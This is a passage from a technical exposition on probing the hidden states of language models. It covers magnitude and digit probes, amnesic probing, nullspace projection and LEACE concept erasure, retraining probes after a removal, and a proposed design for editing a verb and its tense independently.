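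Probing for magnitude is a less demanding test. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a linear probe predicts the base-2 logarithm of a number from the hidden state at the numeral's last token. An error of 0.1 on this scale is about 7% of the number, whether the number is 50 or 5,000. A probe can therefore predict magnitude well without distinguishing 5,000 from 5,001.

How well a probe reads individual digits depends on its type. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tested probes on three-digit arithmetic problems. In deeper layers, probes recovered the digits of the model's answer accurately, except for linear probes, which did poorly. One alternative was a circular probe, which projects the hidden state onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle. This probe can read digits arranged in a circle, like the days of the week. No single direction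 captures such an arrangement.

Exact numbers can also become harder to decode in deeper layers while a relation between them stays easy to decode. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) describes linear probes on a model continuing number sequences. The difference to add next remained linearly decodable throughout the layers, while the last number in the sequence gradually became less decodable. The two probes read different token positions, which may also contribute to the contrast.

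The probes also had only 4,500 training examples to fit 4,096 weights, with no penalty on large weights. If the coordinates of the hidden states varied independently, ordinary least squares would have about 11 times the squared error of the best linear probe on new examples. Where the best linear probe left 1% of the variation in a number unexplained, the fitted probe would leave about 11% unexplained, and 5% would become 56%. Part of the decline could therefore be a small loss of linear structure that the shortage of training data magnified.

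## Removing a direction and training the probe again

In Llama, Cacioli's probe for numbers below 10 worked at every main layer, but its direction affected the model's comparisons mainly in the early layers. A model may not use everything a probe can read. To find out what it uses, researchers remove a property from the hidden state and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The removal can fail by leaving the property in place or by damaging something else.

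### Properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A second version had the same number of sentence pairs but mixed tenses. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences, with different verbs in the training and test sets.

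For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate after training on past-tense sentences only and 82.9% after training on mixed tenses. The researchers made the same comparison for four types of network and three properties: tense, whether the subject was singular or plural, and whether the object was singular or plural. The largest difference in the 12 comparisons was 2.6 points.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In a separate comparison on the full data, starting from random word vectors lowered the probe's accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%, where guessing gives 50%. But even with random starting vectors, probe accuracy was about the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

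Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe detected the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less information about it and did the task just as well, so spare capacity may be one reason irrelevant details persist.

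### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the property and measuring how much worse the model does. Their removal method is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. For a label with two values, it works like this:

1. Train a linear probe and scale its weight vector to length 1. Call the result ŵ.
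2. Remove that direction from every hidden state: h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ
3. Train a new probe on the results, remove its direction too, and continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

For example, if h is (3, 4) and ŵ is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). With more than two labels, each round removes one direction per label.

The method protects only against linear probes. After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

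Elazar and colleagues removed six properties from BERT's final hidden states, which have 768 numbers each, and had BERT predict the words from what was left. BERT could see each word it had to predict, so its accuracy was high to begin with. These are four of the results, in percent:

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After removing random directions |
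|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Type of name | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could easily find where phrases start, but BERT did no worse without that information. Part of speech did seem to matter. When the researchers hid the words from BERT, removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT also began to predict content words where grammatical ones belonged, such as "rotate" for "and", as we would expect if it had lost part-of-speech information.

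The dependency result is much weaker, since removing 738 of 768 directions leaves almost nothing of the hidden state.

### A category along two directions

The four words from the earlier toy example show why one round may not be enough. Suppose that the first coordinate is 1 for animals and −1 for tools, and that the second places the words on a line, as in model B:

| Word | Hidden state | Probe's direction removed | Category removed by LEACE |
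|---|---|---|---|
| robin | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0.5) |
| trout | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −0.5) |
| hammer | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0.5) |
| saw | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) | (0, −0.5) |

A least-squares probe for the category uses only the first coordinate, which already equals the label. Removing that direction gives the third column. Suppose the model outputs "alive" whenever the second coordinate is positive. Removing the first coordinate then leaves its answers unchanged. A new probe trained after the removal still classifies all four words correctly from the second coordinate, which the model also uses. Without training a new probe, a researcher might conclude from the unchanged answers that the model doesn't use the category.

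If the model used the first coordinate instead, removing it would make the model's answers much less accurate. The new probe would still classify perfectly, because the hidden state would still contain another copy of the category.

A second round of nullspace projection also removes the second coordinate, leaving (0, 0) for every word. This erases the category, but it also erases the difference between robin and trout.

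The last column shows a gentler method. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average hidden state. The method makes the averages equal while moving the hidden states as little as possible. It whitens the space, as Park and colleagues did with unembedding vectors, removes the directions that correlate with the label, and undoes the whitening. For a label with two values and hidden states that average zero, this comes to

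h′ = h − (h · w)m

where m points from one class average to the other, and w is the least-squares probe vector, scaled so that w · m = 1. Here w is (1, 0) and m is (1, 1.5), so robin becomes (1, 2) − (1, 1.5) = (0, 0.5).

Nullspace projection measures and subtracts along the same direction. LEACE measures along the probe vector and subtracts along the difference between the classes, which is the distinction between probe vectors and representation vectors from the "cat" and "happy" example. Both class averages are now (0, 0). A probe can still tell the first item of each category from the second, but it can't identify the exact word, because the word determines the category.

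### How much of the effect was damage

In an experiment on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions and nullspace projection 360. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the amnesic probing study with both methods. BERT's word accuracy was 94.1% before any removal. Afterwards it was, in percent:

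| Property | Nullspace projection | Same number of random directions | LEACE | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

In the first two rows, removing random directions did more harm than nullspace projection, so the drops in those rows are not evidence that BERT uses the properties. With LEACE, removing each property had a larger effect than removing random directions, but the effects were much smaller than with nullspace projection. Removing dependency lowered performance by 7 points with LEACE, compared with 85 with nullspace projection.

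LEACE can cause damage too, especially when applied at every layer. *LEACE* did this for part of speech and measured prediction loss in bits per byte of text. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while random removal left it at 0.69. In Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 0.64 to 3.57. Predicting tokens from their frequencies alone would give a loss of 2.66 on the same text. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should not do worse than that, so some of the rise in Pythia must have another cause.

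### Retraining the probe after the removal

Many researchers still remove only the one direction that the probe found. In *Refit the Probe*, a study from June 2026, Yuhang Jiang tested whether this removes the property. The networks had to give an answer after every symbol in a sequence:

- For parity, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even.
- For bracket matching, how many brackets were currently open, up to ten.
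- For permutations, how three objects were arranged after a series of swaps and rotations, with six possible arrangements.

Jiang used transformers, two kinds of recurrent network (LSTM and GRU), and Mamba and Mamba-2, which also update a running state but with a simpler rule. Each network had four layers and hidden states of 128 numbers. Training each of the five architectures four times on each of three tasks produced 60 networks.

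After one direction was removed, a newly trained probe was within 2 points of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 cases. On bracket matching, the removal lowered task accuracy by close to a third, although new probes could still read the answer as well as before. On parity and permutations, the main text reports that task accuracy fell by at most 4.9%, but an appendix gives average drops of 19% and 32% for two of the parity networks. The paper does not explain the difference. Because the property was still there after the removal, neither a large nor a small drop in task accuracy shows whether the network needed it.

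Jiang then used nullspace projection to remove up to 100 directions. The loss below is the share of above-chance accuracy that the network lost:

| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 65.6% (50%) | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51.2% (50%) | 46% | 0% |
| Permutations, transformer | 96 | 19.4% (16.7%) | 97% | 4% |

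For bracket matching, removing 100 random directions was already destructive, so Jiang compared the losses after removing 32. The transformer lost 83%, compared with 4% for random directions, and the LSTM lost 57%, compared with 28%.

These results suggest that the networks do use what the probes read on parity and permutations, whereas the one-direction tests suggested they hardly did. But for those two tasks, the removal was nearly always at the last layer, after which the network only rescales the vector and applies its linear output matrix. The probe's label was also the answer the network had to give. If no linear probe can read the answer at that point, the output matrix will probably fail too, so a large loss is mostly to be expected from the design. The loss is therefore little evidence about whether a language model uses part of speech in its middle layers.

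One Mamba network was an exception. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe for parity performed at chance, but the network's accuracy did not fall. The final rescaling is nonlinear and may have made the answer readable again.

Jiang found similar losses on parity in two small pretrained models, 71% for Pythia-160M and 89% for Mamba-130M, compared with less than 3% for random directions. But the removal was often incomplete in these models, and only 4 of 16 runs brought new probes down to chance within the limit of 256 directions.

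### When category and detail go together

The opposite error occurs when the removal takes away too much. Suppose that a dataset contains animals and tools, and that 90% of the animals have short names and 90% of the tools have long ones. The first coordinate gives the category, and the second is 1 for short words and −1 for long ones:

| Word | Share of the data | Hidden state | After LEACE removes the category |
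|---|---|---|---|
| Short animal | 45% | (1, 1) | (0, 0.2) |
| Long animal | 5% | (1, −1) | (0, −1.8) |
| Short tool | 5% | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.8) |
| Long tool | 45% | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.2) |

Suppose also that the model places line breaks using only the sign of the second coordinate, which has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. It almost never misclassifies a word's length before the removal, but afterwards it misclassifies 16% of the short animals and long tools, and these errors amount to 14% of all words. A researcher who saw the line breaks get worse would wrongly conclude that the model uses the category to place them.

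Nullspace projection does worse here. Its first round removes only the first coordinate. A new probe can then predict the category from the length with 90% accuracy, so the second round deletes the length altogether.

The example also shows a limit of retraining the probe. A new probe may succeed because the category has a second direction of its own, or because the probe predicts the category from a correlated detail.

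Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that a probe can pick up correlated features even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. This happens when the correlated features also help with the examples closest to the probe's boundary, because using both gives a wider margin. In their experiments, nullspace projection removed more of the information needed for the main task as the correlation grew, until the classifier did no better than chance. They argue that amnesic probing has the same flaw.

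LEACE avoids some of this damage, but the underlying conflict remains. In the table, animals and tools now have the same average, so a linear probe on all the words fails. But among short words alone, animals are at 0.2 and tools at 1.8, so a probe can separate them. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that when two labels with two values each are correlated, removing one across the whole dataset must either destroy all linear information about the other or leave the removed label linearly decodable among inputs that have the same value of the other label. They found that the removed label was still decodable in this way in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces.

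### Controls that help

The best protection is balanced data. If short and long names are equally common among animals and tools, m becomes (1, 0) and LEACE leaves the length unchanged. If the data can't be balanced, a researcher can remove the category separately among short and long words. In their work on occupations and gender, Ravfogel and colleagues similarly trained each round's probe on people from a single occupation.

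The random control should remove as many directions as the real edit, and preferably as much variation. Jiang matched the variation for single directions, and these controls lowered accuracy by at most 0.4%. For larger removals, Jiang matched only the number of directions. Probe directions often carried tens of times more variation than random ones, so part of the larger accuracy losses could come from removing more of the hidden state.

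Researchers also need to train new probes at later layers, because a model can rebuild what they removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes at later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 for removals from higher layers. A small change in behaviour after an early removal may therefore mean that later layers recovered the property from the words. To deal with this recovery in their swaps, Gurnee and colleagues held the J-lens coordinates fixed at later layers.

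Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the correct labels after the removal and retrained its output layer. For the 12 part-of-speech tags, its accuracy at predicting words rose from 61.9% to 97.3%, higher than before the removal. This suggests that the missing labels caused the drop in accuracy, but the correct labels were also new information, and the retraining could have repaired other damage. A more direct check is to measure the property that was supposed to survive, using both a new probe and a task that depends on that property.

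### What reaches the output scores

A model can also pass on information that has no visible effect on its answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues, who asked models whether an object was present in an image, trained linear probes on the scores that the models gave to possible answer tokens. A probe on the two highest scores, in practice those for "Yes" and "No", sees little more than the answer itself. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial scenes of coloured shapes:

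| Input to the probe | Colour of the object (guessing 12%) | Shape (33%) | Size (50%) | Average error in counting other objects (baseline 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, best layer | 85% | 100% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Top 2 scores | 14% | 37% | 56% | 1.78 |
| About as many scores as layers (30–40) | 84% | 87% | 73% | 1.51 |
| Fifteen times as many | 85% | 100% | 87% | 0.84 |
| Only the top 20 visible for each question | 48% | 64% | 67% | 1.55 |

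The top two scores revealed almost nothing about colour, but the top few dozen revealed nearly as much as the hidden state. The scores preserved less of the information about the other objects. The last row simulates commercial services that show users only the 20 highest scores.

The colour and shape figures could reflect information from the question rather than the image, because the questions often named these attributes, as in "Is there a blue cylinder?" The probes also recovered attributes that the question had not mentioned, though less accurately.

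We should expect so much to survive, because the scores are a linear function of the rescaled final hidden state and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of coordinates. The full list of scores therefore normally preserves everything a linear probe could read from that vector. A detail that a probe can read from the scores must have affected them or been correlated with something that did. But the effect may be limited to tokens the model almost never chooses, in which case it makes no practical difference to the answer.

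### Changing each property while holding the other fixed

Claim 4 is that a model's category and detail can change independently, both in the hidden state and in behaviour. To test this, a researcher has to make both edits. The two properties must also be able to vary separately, which rules out "robin" and "animal" but allows a verb and its tense. Take a prompt that asks the model to repeat the verb from a sentence containing "walked". If claim 4 holds, the results should be:

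| Edit | Tense probe | Verb probe | Verb the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Past | walk | walked |
| Tense only | Present | walk | walks |
| Verb only | Past | sing | sang |

The researcher could set this up as follows:

1. Collect sentences in which every verb, regular or irregular, occurs equally often in both tenses.
2. Compute the tense edit from one group of verbs, as the difference between their average past and present hidden states, and apply it to other verbs. Compute the verb edit from sentences in one tense and apply it in the other.
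3. Train the two probes on data that played no part in computing the edits.
4. Apply random edits of the same size, and also replace the whole hidden state with one from a sentence containing "walks".

Replacing the whole hidden state shows whether the chosen layer and position can affect the answer at all. Jiang did this at layer 22 of the pretrained Mamba model (its layers are numbered 0 to 23), using hidden states from sequences with a different parity. The replacements produced 97.5% of the difference in the output score, although removing any single probe direction had shown no clear effect on the same task. If replacing the whole state changes "walked" to "walks" and the tense edit does not, the edit has probably missed the part of the hidden state that the model uses.

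If the tense edit also changes the verb, or makes the model write nonsense, the two properties are not independent under that edit. If the tense edit changes only the tense but the verb edit also changes the tense, the separation holds only for the tense edit. If both probes respond as predicted and the model still writes "walked", it may be using another copy of the edited information, perhaps one it can reach through attention to other positions.

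Researchers have carried out parts of this design. Li and Subramani checked their inflection edits only with a probe, and the RAVEL benchmark scores edits only by the model's answers. Applying both measurements to the same edits would show whether a failed edit left the hidden state unchanged or changed something the model does not use.
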